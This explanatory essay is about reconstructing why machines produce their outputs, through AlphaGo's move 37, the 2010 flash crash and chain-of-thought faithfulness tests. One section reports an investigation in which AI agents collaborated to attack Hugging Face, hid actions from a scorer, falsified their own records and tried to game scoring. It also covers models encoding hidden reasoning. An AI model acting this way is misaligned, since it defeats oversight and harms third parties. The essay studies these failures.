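# Reconstructing the logic of machine outputs that outpace human reasoning

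## What it means to recover the logic of a machine's output

A reconstruction is an account, worked out after the fact, of why a machine produced a given output. An engineer may need one to repair a fault, a court to decide who is liable, and a scientist to learn from a result that no colleague would have reached. Reconstructions are based on the record, which is whatever the system or its operators saved while it ran, such as logs, messages, timestamps and written reasoning. The system also passes through intermediate steps between input and output, some written as text and others existing only as numbers inside the machine. Programmers of older software could often trace an output back through rules they had written themselves. A neural network contains no such rules, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Its builders can inspect every one of those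 numbers without learning why the network produced a particular output.

A much-cited case is a game of Go that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played in Seoul in March 2016. It was the second of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, a move called a shoulder hit that players normally make closer to the edge of the board. A viewer of the broadcast recalls in the online discussion *What was so great about move 37* that Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to answer. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. He said he needed about ten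 seconds to see how the stone worked with the black stones already in place. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to propose moves and another, which DeepMind calls the value network, to predict the winner. It trained first on thousands of expert human games, then on games between versions of itself. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that Google Arts & Culture attributes to AlphaGo's own calculations. The figure does not measure how strongly AlphaGo favoured the move or how good the move was. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

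Later programs have made the move look less strange. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, a freely available Go program, and found that KataGo would have played the same move after first making one other exchange. KataGo's main developer, writing in the same online discussion as the viewer, says that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. The developer adds that the move hardly changes the evaluation of the position and that both players had other options about as good.

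None of this explains the move yet. The discussion began because someone who had never played Go offered up to $100 for an explanation and was ready to study it for up to eight hours. Experts had noticed the move within seconds, but years later the developer, who was unusually well placed to explain it, answered that there is probably no practical way to put the reasons for it into words.

### Speed, volume and complexity

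The phrase "faster than human reasoning" runs together three obstacles that behave quite differently once the event is over.

The plainest way a machine can outpace human reasoning is speed, when its output arrives before anyone can think. Speed played no part in AlphaGo's move 37. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that both players used their full two hours and went into overtime. Where speed is the only obstacle, a saved record removes it, because people can study the record for as long as they like. AlphaGo also played games against itself, and Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, went through them afterwards with the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. In one game White's 20th move looks so odd that Fan assures readers it is not a misprint. He asked his two colleagues about another unusual exchange, near the start, and they replied that it loses nothing. Speed still matters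 a great deal to anyone who wants to stop an output before it takes effect, but that is a problem of control.

A record can also be complete and legible but too long for one person to keep up with. Many language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose, for illustration, that a system writes 100 tokens a second and that a token averages 0.75 words. It then writes 4,500 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need about 19 hours to read an hour of the system's output.

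The answer depends on the kind of reading. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which means 26 readers at the slow end and 15 at the fast end. Brysbaert also reports the rates that reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed for different purposes, which give a wider range.

| Kind of reading | Words a minute | Readers needed for 4,500 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising (Carver's rate) | 138 | 33 |
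| Learning for a test (Carver's rate) | 200 | 23 |
| Average silent reading of non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 | 19 |
| Skimming for ideas (Carver's rate) | 450 | 10 |
| Scanning for particular words (Carver's rate) | 650 | 7 |

Somebody checking an argument is probably nearer the top of the table than the middle. Speed-reading would not solve the problem. According to the research Brysbaert reviews, people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and even at that rate five readers would be needed. Eight hours of output at the assumed rate comes to about 2.2 million words, which would take one person reading full-time nearly four working weeks.

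Nineteen readers would finish the text in time, but none would have read all of it, so they would miss connections between the parts. For example, if the system adopts an assumption in one reader's portion and drops it without comment in another's, neither reader could notice.

Complexity remains an obstacle even when a reader has plenty of time and little to read, because the steps do not correspond to any concept that a person has. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, with nothing on it labelled turbulence, entropy or temperature. However fast they read, a reader would need the concept of temperature before they could look for it in the numbers. Physicists already had that concept, but a trained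 network might be weighing thousands of features of a Go board at once, and the weights may have no shorter description.

Move 37 seems to be almost purely a case of complexity. A Go program chooses a move by examining a search tree, the branching set of possible moves and replies. KataGo's developer thinks the plausible sequences in that tree, and the shapes they lead to, are obvious to a Go player. On this view, the difficulty lies in judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, rather than in finding some very deep sequence. If that is right, someone could read AlphaGo's entire search tree and still not know the reason for the move. This is one person's view, based on experience with KataGo rather than AlphaGo, but KataGo's network gives the move a high probability before any searching, which supports it.

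The person who asked for the explanation was more hopeful, thinking that most strategies machines have discovered turned out to be comprehensible when properly explained, and that understanding generally improves fairly smoothly with effort. The developer partly agrees and sees the move as on a continuum with human play, since a leading professional may also choose by intuition a move that strong amateurs would never consider. On either view, whether a step is too complex depends on who is trying to understand it.

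### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science encountered this problem in computer simulations before it became pressing for neural networks. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not at that time know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Missing a single relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. Opacity is also relative to a person and a time. When it comes from speed alone, it is temporary, so a process that is opaque to a spectator during the game may be transparent to an analyst a month later.

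His stronger notion is essential epistemic opacity, which applies when a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of the relevant elements of a process. Volume alone can make a process opaque in this sense, even if nothing in it is conceptually difficult. A system writing without pause at the rate assumed above would need about thirteen months to produce more than a person could read in sixty years at eight hours a day. Humphreys says the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that people, even working in groups, have no practical way to repeat or understand them. Reconstruction needs to treat speed and complexity separately, because a saved record helps only with speed.

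Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the word "relevant" puts the definition in a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, they clearly matter, but there are few enough for a scientist to know them. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The same choice arises in Go. AlphaGo's decision is quite accessible when described as a few dozen candidate moves with their scores, but it is hopeless to follow as arithmetic inside the networks, and most of that arithmetic is of no interest to anyone.

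Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition treats opacity as a matter of degree, so it leaves room for progress in a way that defining opacity as the impossibility of understanding would not. Philosophers disagree about how much progress to expect. Julian Newman, as Beisbart summarises him, argues that appropriate software construction can avoid the opacity of simulations. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. Newman's remedy fits programs that people assemble from parts they have designed, but it is harder to see how to apply it to a network whose internal organisation came out of training.

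### Checking an output and understanding it

One response to opacity is only to verify the output, which means establishing that it is correct without needing to know how the machine reached it. Mathematicians have dealt with a version of this since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer. The computer had to show that more than 1,000 configurations each have a certain property, which no person could do by hand in a reasonable time.

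Beisbart uses a thought experiment to show that even perfect checking is not enough for understanding. Susan, a super-scientist for whom the speed and volume of computations are no obstacle, knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked every step. She knows that a certain variable exceeded 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it exceeded 0.8 while two other variables were above 0.1. This does not mean that she grasps that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or that she can work out what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

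The example is artificial, but ordinary ones are easy to find. When AI Sensei analyzed the second game with KataGo, the analysis gave evidence that move 37 was sound but did not explain why. AlphaGo's victory is much weaker evidence, because by KataGo's evaluation the move did not decide the game. A check like this is enough for many purposes, but not for knowing whether the same method will work in the next case.

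### Four grades of recovery

Understanding comes in degrees. Beisbart uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of six abilities that go with understanding why something is so. They include following another person's explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusions when the case is slightly different. A coarser scale of four grades is convenient for machine outputs, and Go has examples of each.

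The lowest grade is saying what happened. The game record lists every move in order, and DeepMind could add figures from inside the program. The American Go E-Journal reported that after the second game DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Nobody could have learned this by looking at the board, but it doesn't give the reasons for the moves.

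The next step is to explain why the system produced this output rather than a specific alternative, which philosophers call a contrastive explanation. A rejected alternative is an option that the system evaluated, or could have produced, but did not choose. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) gives a good example. When a player invades a corner at the 3-3 point, the textbook continuation includes some exchanges that make the corner safe but give the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left those exchanges out. According to Baker and Fan, the invader then keeps the territory, can still escape or finish the sequence later, and concedes only moderate influence. A contrastive explanation for move 37 may be disappointing even if someone finds one. If several moves were about equally good, AlphaGo may have chosen move 37 because of a tiny difference in score.

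A person who has grasped the logic should also be able to predict new outputs. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well someone given an explanation can predict what the system will do with unseen inputs. A reader of Baker and Fan could look at new corner positions, predict in each whether AlphaGo would omit the exchanges, and count the correct predictions. A fair test has to forbid running a second copy of the program, which would give a perfect score but teach the reader nothing. Building a system doesn't make someone better at predicting it. AlphaGo's team had designed the whole training procedure, yet one of its creators, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

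The highest grade is using the logic oneself. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's leading players, had won a tournament game with the program's variation of the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated corner sequence. One win is weak evidence that the variation is good, and a player can repeat a memorised sequence without using the logic behind it. An amateur in the discussion of move 37 admits that players at his level dropped some old sequences simply because they had heard that they were bad. It would be better evidence if a player departed from the sequence in the right places when the surrounding position changed.

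People can reach the highest grade without passing through the middle ones. KataGo's developer suspects that professionals who would now find move 37 natural have mostly retrained their intuition, by practising with programs and against opponents who do the same, rather than learned reasons they could state. He also guesses that rapid, consistent feedback has helped players more than any large strategic idea. If he is right, a person can learn a skill from a machine while the skill remains about as hard to explain as before. Researchers have since studied Go professionals for evidence of what they learn from machines.

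### Faithful and plausible accounts

An explanation of a machine's output can satisfy everyone who hears it and still be wrong. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, and merely plausible if the factors it names could have produced it or would have led a sensible person to do the same. For example, the developer warns that an explanation of move 37 might stop people's curiosity without being real.

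Baker and Fan discuss a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge, a way of playing that a Go proverb associates with defeat. The stones secured only four points. They write that the program accepted this because it was worthwhile to keep White's stones separated, and it went on to wear down White's influence from above and below. This explanation fits the position very well, and Fan knew AlphaGo's play better than almost any other professional, which gives it some weight. Still, it is a strong player's interpretation of the position, and Baker and Fan offer no test of whether separating White's stones drove the program's choice.

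Such a test would change the supposed cause and watch the effect. Researchers could set up a similar position in which White's groups are already safely connected and see whether the program still plays on the second line. If it does, the account is wrong about the cause, however well it reads. Researchers can also run this kind of test inside a system, which is called an intervention. They alter part of the text it writes, or part of its activations (the numbers a network computes for a particular input), and see whether the output changes as the account predicts. The experiment has to use the system being explained. KataGo and AlphaGo would both play at move 37's point, but they may arrive at it through different computations, so a faithful account of KataGo's choice could be merely plausible as an account of AlphaGo's.

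## Reconstructing events from records

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol took turns, so nobody doubted the order of their moves or who had made each one. When thousands of programs act at once on different computers, investigators have to establish those facts before they can ask why anything happened. They collect the records, correct for differences between the clocks, put the events in order and match each action to whoever or whatever carried it out. Then they propose causes and test them against the data. In practice they repeat these steps several times, because testing a cause often reveals that a record is missing.

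Timestamps from different computers may not show which of two events came first, because the computers' clocks can disagree. If two clocks may differ by up to 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), an event stamped 5 milliseconds before an event on the other computer may in fact have happened after it. Sometimes the speed of light can rule out a causal link between events. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied a stock market crash partly by tracking how activity spread between one exchange's computers in Chicago and another's in Carteret, New Jersey. The two sites are roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, and light takes nearly 4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so an event in Carteret that came 2 milliseconds after one in Chicago cannot have been a response to it.

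Establishing the order of events mostly helps to rule causes out. An earlier event may have had no effect on a later one, or something else may have produced both. A proposed cause must also have reached the people or programs it supposedly affected, and it should explain details that nobody had in mind when proposing it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:41 pm on 6 May 2010, US share prices began to fall. In four and a half minutes they lost 5 to 6 per cent, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped by about 1,000 points. The index regained nearly all of those points in the next fifteen minutes. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. No economic news explained such a sudden fall and recovery. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, which involved 286 securities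 according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US share market regulator.

The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date). Their staffs published preliminary findings after twelve days. Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out on 30 September, nearly five months after a crash that lasted only minutes.

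The amount of data explains part of the delay. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) estimated it at five to ten terabytes, in hundreds of millions of records. Over 17 million trades took place between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. alone. A bigger problem was that the records came from dozens of sources, and staff had to calibrate their timestamps against each other. The public data feed gave only the best offers at each exchange. The vast majority of orders were at worse prices, and no single record covered those orders across markets. Most of them were cancelled without leading to a trade.

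In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, the SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) reported that every exchange had its own formats and conventions, and that a dedicated team needed three months to get the order data for shares into one database. People who knew the systems warned him that nobody could reconstruct the day's trading to the millisecond. The team mostly worked minute by minute instead. Berman accepted that this could hide very brief events but thought it was more than enough for studying liquidity, meaning how readily traders can find someone to buy from or sell to.

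The CFTC had an easier job because the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, trades on a single exchange. CFTC staff had all the relevant data within a few weeks. They examined the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Across the full book, offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and only about 1,000 a few minutes later. Offers close to the current price had been stable for most of the day, which could have reassured anyone watching only that part of the book.

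Once the SEC's database was ready, the staffs could compare the two markets. Buyers had also disappeared from the share markets, but only after the E-mini had run short of them, so their disappearance could not have set off the initial fall.

Interviews weakened another explanation, the preliminary report's suggestion that conflicting rules at different exchanges had made things worse because one exchange might slow trading in a share while others carried on. SEC staff interviewed trading firms and exchanges throughout the summer, and Berman says they expected to hear a lot about those rules. Most firms instead said that prices were moving so fast that they were reaching their own risk limits, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a fault in the data. Many decided to trade less or to stop.

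#### The automated seller

The staffs noticed early on that a single firm, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed, had sold 75,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:51. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that they were worth over $4 billion. The size of these sales alone could not explain the crash. About half of them came after 2:45, when the price was already recovering, and the preliminary report noted that this trader and others had carried out similarly large trades before.

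The CFTC then looked beyond the order's effect on the price and examined, second by second, how it had affected other traders. Berman says that the effect took a few minutes to spread, as trading programs reacted to the selling. The seller was also using a program, which, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, such a program sells 1,800 in the next. If they exchange 40,000, it sells 3,600, even if the extra volume consists of traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

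The final report attributed the crash to this order arriving when traders were already nervous about the European debt crisis. Chilton said there was "no one culprit". The report's explanation accounts for the delay between the start of the selling and the collapse, which a simple comparison of sales and prices does not.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same title), used records that identify the account behind each trade. They found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, did not change their pattern of trading in the E-mini when prices fell. The preliminary report had found that six accounts that routinely both bought and sold partly withdrew, with their share of transactions falling from about 50 per cent to 46 per cent by the time trading paused. The two results are compatible, because the groups are not the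 same and the change was small, but an investigator who had seen only one of them might describe the machines' behaviour rather differently.

#### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 London police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in the city, and the US government alleged that he had contributed to the crash. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. His sell orders were large but far enough from the current price that they were unlikely to go through. Experts for the government argued that a surplus of such orders significantly affects later prices.

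Aldrich and colleagues tested this using data on every change to the visible part of the E-mini's order book, recorded to the millisecond. They found that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, which was consistent with the government's case. Across a variety of sample days, however, such surpluses had little or no relationship with later price changes. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao and that he could not have foreseen it. Their findings supported the regulators' original explanation.

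This is good evidence against the strongest version of the government's claim, but it describes average behaviour, and trading on 6 May was unusual. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs may have been monitoring these distant orders, and that their withdrawal could have mattered. Nobody can disprove this, because analysts have never had access to the programs that were running. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, a large sell order produces a crash under similar conditions. This shows that the regulators' explanation could be sufficient, though Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other models might fit as well. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his conviction does not establish how his deceptive orders affected the market.

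They also found from the timestamps that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index as the E-mini, had begun to arrive late at about the time the crash started. The official explanation had not featured these delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders might have withdrawn because the data looked wrong and come back when the label explained why. Or the delays might have been a symptom of the rapid trading.

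Another possible explanation for the recovery is that the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. The pause and the relabelling came so close together that timing alone cannot separate their effects. Berman's interviews are some evidence against the explanation based on late reports, since most of the firms that withdrew used direct feeds from the exchanges and said that the public feed had not been much of a problem. Aldrich and colleagues call their suggestion preliminary.

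#### The Consolidated Audit Trail

At the end of May 2010, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single system to track orders across all US share markets. Berman said that if it had existed before the crash, he could have given his speech a few months earlier. The CFTC and SEC staffs expected it to provide in real time most of the data needed for a similar reconstruction, and the rest within days. The Fiscal Times reported that the SEC estimated its cost at $4 billion. The SEC adopted the requirement in 2012, and brokers began reporting to the system in 2020.

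The trail addresses the three months that Berman's colleagues spent assembling data on shares, but the crash began in futures. According to a summary by Delta Strategy Group (2017), Joseph Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading told a congressional subcommittee in 2017 that the trail did not include futures, and he urged the SEC to work with the CFTC to add them. Even a trail that covered both markets would probably not have settled the argument about Sarao, because that argument is about the E-mini, and the CFTC had the complete order book for it within weeks.

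### The OpenAI investigation of August 2026

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using other software. OpenAI had been testing these agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

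OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records at its offices for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. The three had over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

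The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance and describe their answers as preliminary.

| Question | Answer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one | Other models may have played a small part |
| What were their instructions? | To solve each task using one specified software flaw and no other method | Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions |
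| What happened, and in what order? | A day-by-day account, from the first messages to the end of the attack | Most times are estimates, and some actions are missing |
| How did the agents reason? | They wrote that the attack was outside their task, and joined to help the group find ways to cheat | AI assistants chose most of the passages that the investigators read |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from an automated scorer | The investigators may have missed subtler attempts |
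| Did they collaborate? | Yes, with about 700 joining the attack | The AI assistants may have exaggerated how well organised it was |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible | This does not explain why the agents reacted as they did |

#### Finding out what was missing

On the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this left out, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three. With so small a sample, the true share could be between about 4 and 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated this check with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

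OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by whether an agent had interacted with the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the set included nearly all of the relevant agents and a bit over 90 per cent of what those agents did on the board. The method is useful because it compares two records that OpenAI had collected separately. It cannot reveal activity that left no trace in either record, and the investigators know that some agents also communicated elsewhere.

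The larger set also let the investigators correct mistakes about who had done what. Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. By then they could trace almost any message to its author, and they became more confident that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

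#### Reconstructing the clock

The transcripts included approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for the individual actions in between. The agents had sometimes seen the real time while working, for instance when they ran a command that displays the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the other steps evenly between them. If an agent saw the time at 2:00 and again at 2:10, with 20 steps in between, they would date the fifth step to 2:02:30.

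The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The investigators note that these figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test works best within clusters. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow an attack that developed over several days, though it would be useless for a market crash.

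#### Records that the agents had altered

In 2010, the exchanges kept the record of what traders did. In the OpenAI case, some of the agents under investigation had falsified entries in their own records. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for more extensive falsification and found none, but a successful case might be undetectable from the transcript. They argue that if such cases existed, they would expect to see some intermediate ones too, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

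The copy of the message board has a different weakness, because agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By the 19th, they had enough control over the system holding the board to change it fairly easily. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages during the week they studied, but none succeeded. They had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made the copy. They think it unlikely that anyone had changed the board in ways that mattered, partly because the agents had little reason to.

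#### AI assistants as readers

Most of the transcripts were long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, one person reading at an ordinary speed for 40 hours a week would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents read every transcript twelve times, each time looking for a particular kind of behaviour, and picked out passages for the investigators to read themselves.

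The assistants were not very good at it. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries. The later search found 96 affected transcripts but still missed some, including one belonging to the agent that had started the message board, so the figure of 7 per cent is probably too low.

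Some of the mistakes were biased, because the assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to someone else's code under a harmless-looking description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second assistant to check the summary, and it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Greenblatt, who jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", said the assistants were a little sloppy.

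The analysis also had a possible conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have caught it if it had.

These problems affect some findings more than others. When an assistant says that a certain agent wrote a certain message, a person can check that point in the transcript. A claim that the agents were well coordinated is much harder to check, because it depends on which of thousands of episodes the assistant chose to mention. The assistants also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too long to read properly. Still, the investigators say they could not have done anything similar in the time without the assistants. More time and data made a large difference, and Cotra told The New York Times that their view of the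 incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

#### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI's terms excluded several subjects before the work began. The investigators could not examine the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using during training since May, or how the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that this compromise was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. The terms also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

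OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

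### Motive and the effects of training

Both investigations produced a fairly reliable order of events and identified most of the important actors, but they were less successful at explaining why those actors behaved as they did. In 2010, SEC staff could not question the trading programs, but they could ask people why they had stopped trading, and the answers changed the explanation.

The OpenAI agents' transcripts provide something like an answer, because they contain what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. Written reasoning may not be faithful, but some of the agents' actions support it here. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks, which would be the more obvious guess. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board,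 more than two days before the main attack, so stealing them would have gained them little. They held back because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. There was no such scorer, and the answers they already had would have given them full marks. Without the written reasoning, it would be very hard to guess that a false belief about the scoring caused so much of the activity.

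The agents' written reasoning leaves some of their motives unclear. Some agents took risks that could only benefit others, and their reasoning suggests a general inclination to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. The terms of the investigation did not allow anyone to examine this explanation or, more generally, how training had produced the behaviour.

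The transcripts could not have settled that question, since they only cover what the agents did after training. An investigator would need to run an experiment, such as giving the same model only solvable tasks or comparing it with a version that had not learned to collaborate. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Although nobody can rerun the market of 6 May 2010, OpenAI could in principle restore the model and run these experiments.

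## Intermediate steps that a system writes down

Investigators learned why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely by reading what the agents had written while they worked. That method assumes the text is related to how a model reaches its decisions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers whose models or datasets use chains of thought also treat them as a way to make a model interpretable. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so. Whether the assumption holds depends on the model and the task, and researchers have several ways to check it.

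### Why the text can be part of the computation

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. Then it repeats this with the longer text. Once it has written that 17 × 24 = 408, 408 is part of its input, so it does not need to work out the product again.

Writing also lets a model compute for longer. Its network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below. If a problem needs more successive steps than there are layers, the model cannot finish it in one pass. But it can write down a partial result, which then enters the bottom layer as input for the next token. Korbak and colleagues note in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that prompting a model to think out loud makes it more capable and moves more of the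 relevant computation into ordinary language.

Early chains of thought came from models told to think step by step. Korbak and colleagues trust these less than those from reasoning models, because such text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other output. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes whatever led to a good result more likely. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the first results that convinced the company this would scale came in mid-2023. If the reward depends only on the answer, training favours whatever text helps the model reach a good one, whether or not a person can follow the text.

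A model's answer may not depend on the intermediate steps it writes down. Suppose a model receives a question q, writes a chain c with probability P(c | q), and then gives an answer a with probability P(a | q, c). The question appears in both expressions, so it can affect the answer through the chain or directly. If changing c changes P(a | q, c) a great deal, the text is part of the computation. If P(a | q, c) stays about the same whatever the chain contains, the model reaches its answer without relying on the text. Most chains are probably somewhere in between.

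### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

The direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes down is to change those steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). A simple sum shows how their tests work. Suppose someone buys 12 boxes of 4 pens each and 5 loose pens, and the model writes that 12 × 4 = 48 and 48 + 5 = 53.

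In a truncation test, researchers delete the whole chain or everything after 48, and make the model answer at once. If it still answers 53, it did not need the missing text. Researchers can also insert an error by changing 48 to 46 and letting the model continue. An answer of 51 means the model used the written number. If the answer is 53, the model either did not use the number or corrected it. If the text shows no correction, some of the reasoning happened outside the text.

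The paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording of a chain carries information that an ordinary reader would miss. Researchers reword the chain without changing its meaning and check whether the model still gets the right answer as often. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the wording carried such information. Roger and Greenblatt have shown that language models can encode reasoning in text that people cannot interpret, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

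Lanham and colleagues found that how much the answer depended on the chain varied substantially by task. According to the summary in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could often reach the correct answer even when the researchers cut the chain short or inserted an error. Within one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the model with 13 billion unexpectedly depended on its chains the most.

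*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines that result. If a model can do the sum about pens in a single pass, damaging its chain will not change its answer, so this measure will count the model as unfaithful even though every line it wrote was true. Truncation and inserted errors therefore show whether the model needed the text, not whether the text is accurate. A stronger version of the test restarts the chain from the middle many times to see where it leads, and belongs with the study of rejected alternatives.

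### Planted hints

A model can also depend heavily on its chain of thought while omitting from it what most influenced the answer. To detect this, researchers need to know in advance about something that influenced the answer, so they introduce that influence themselves.

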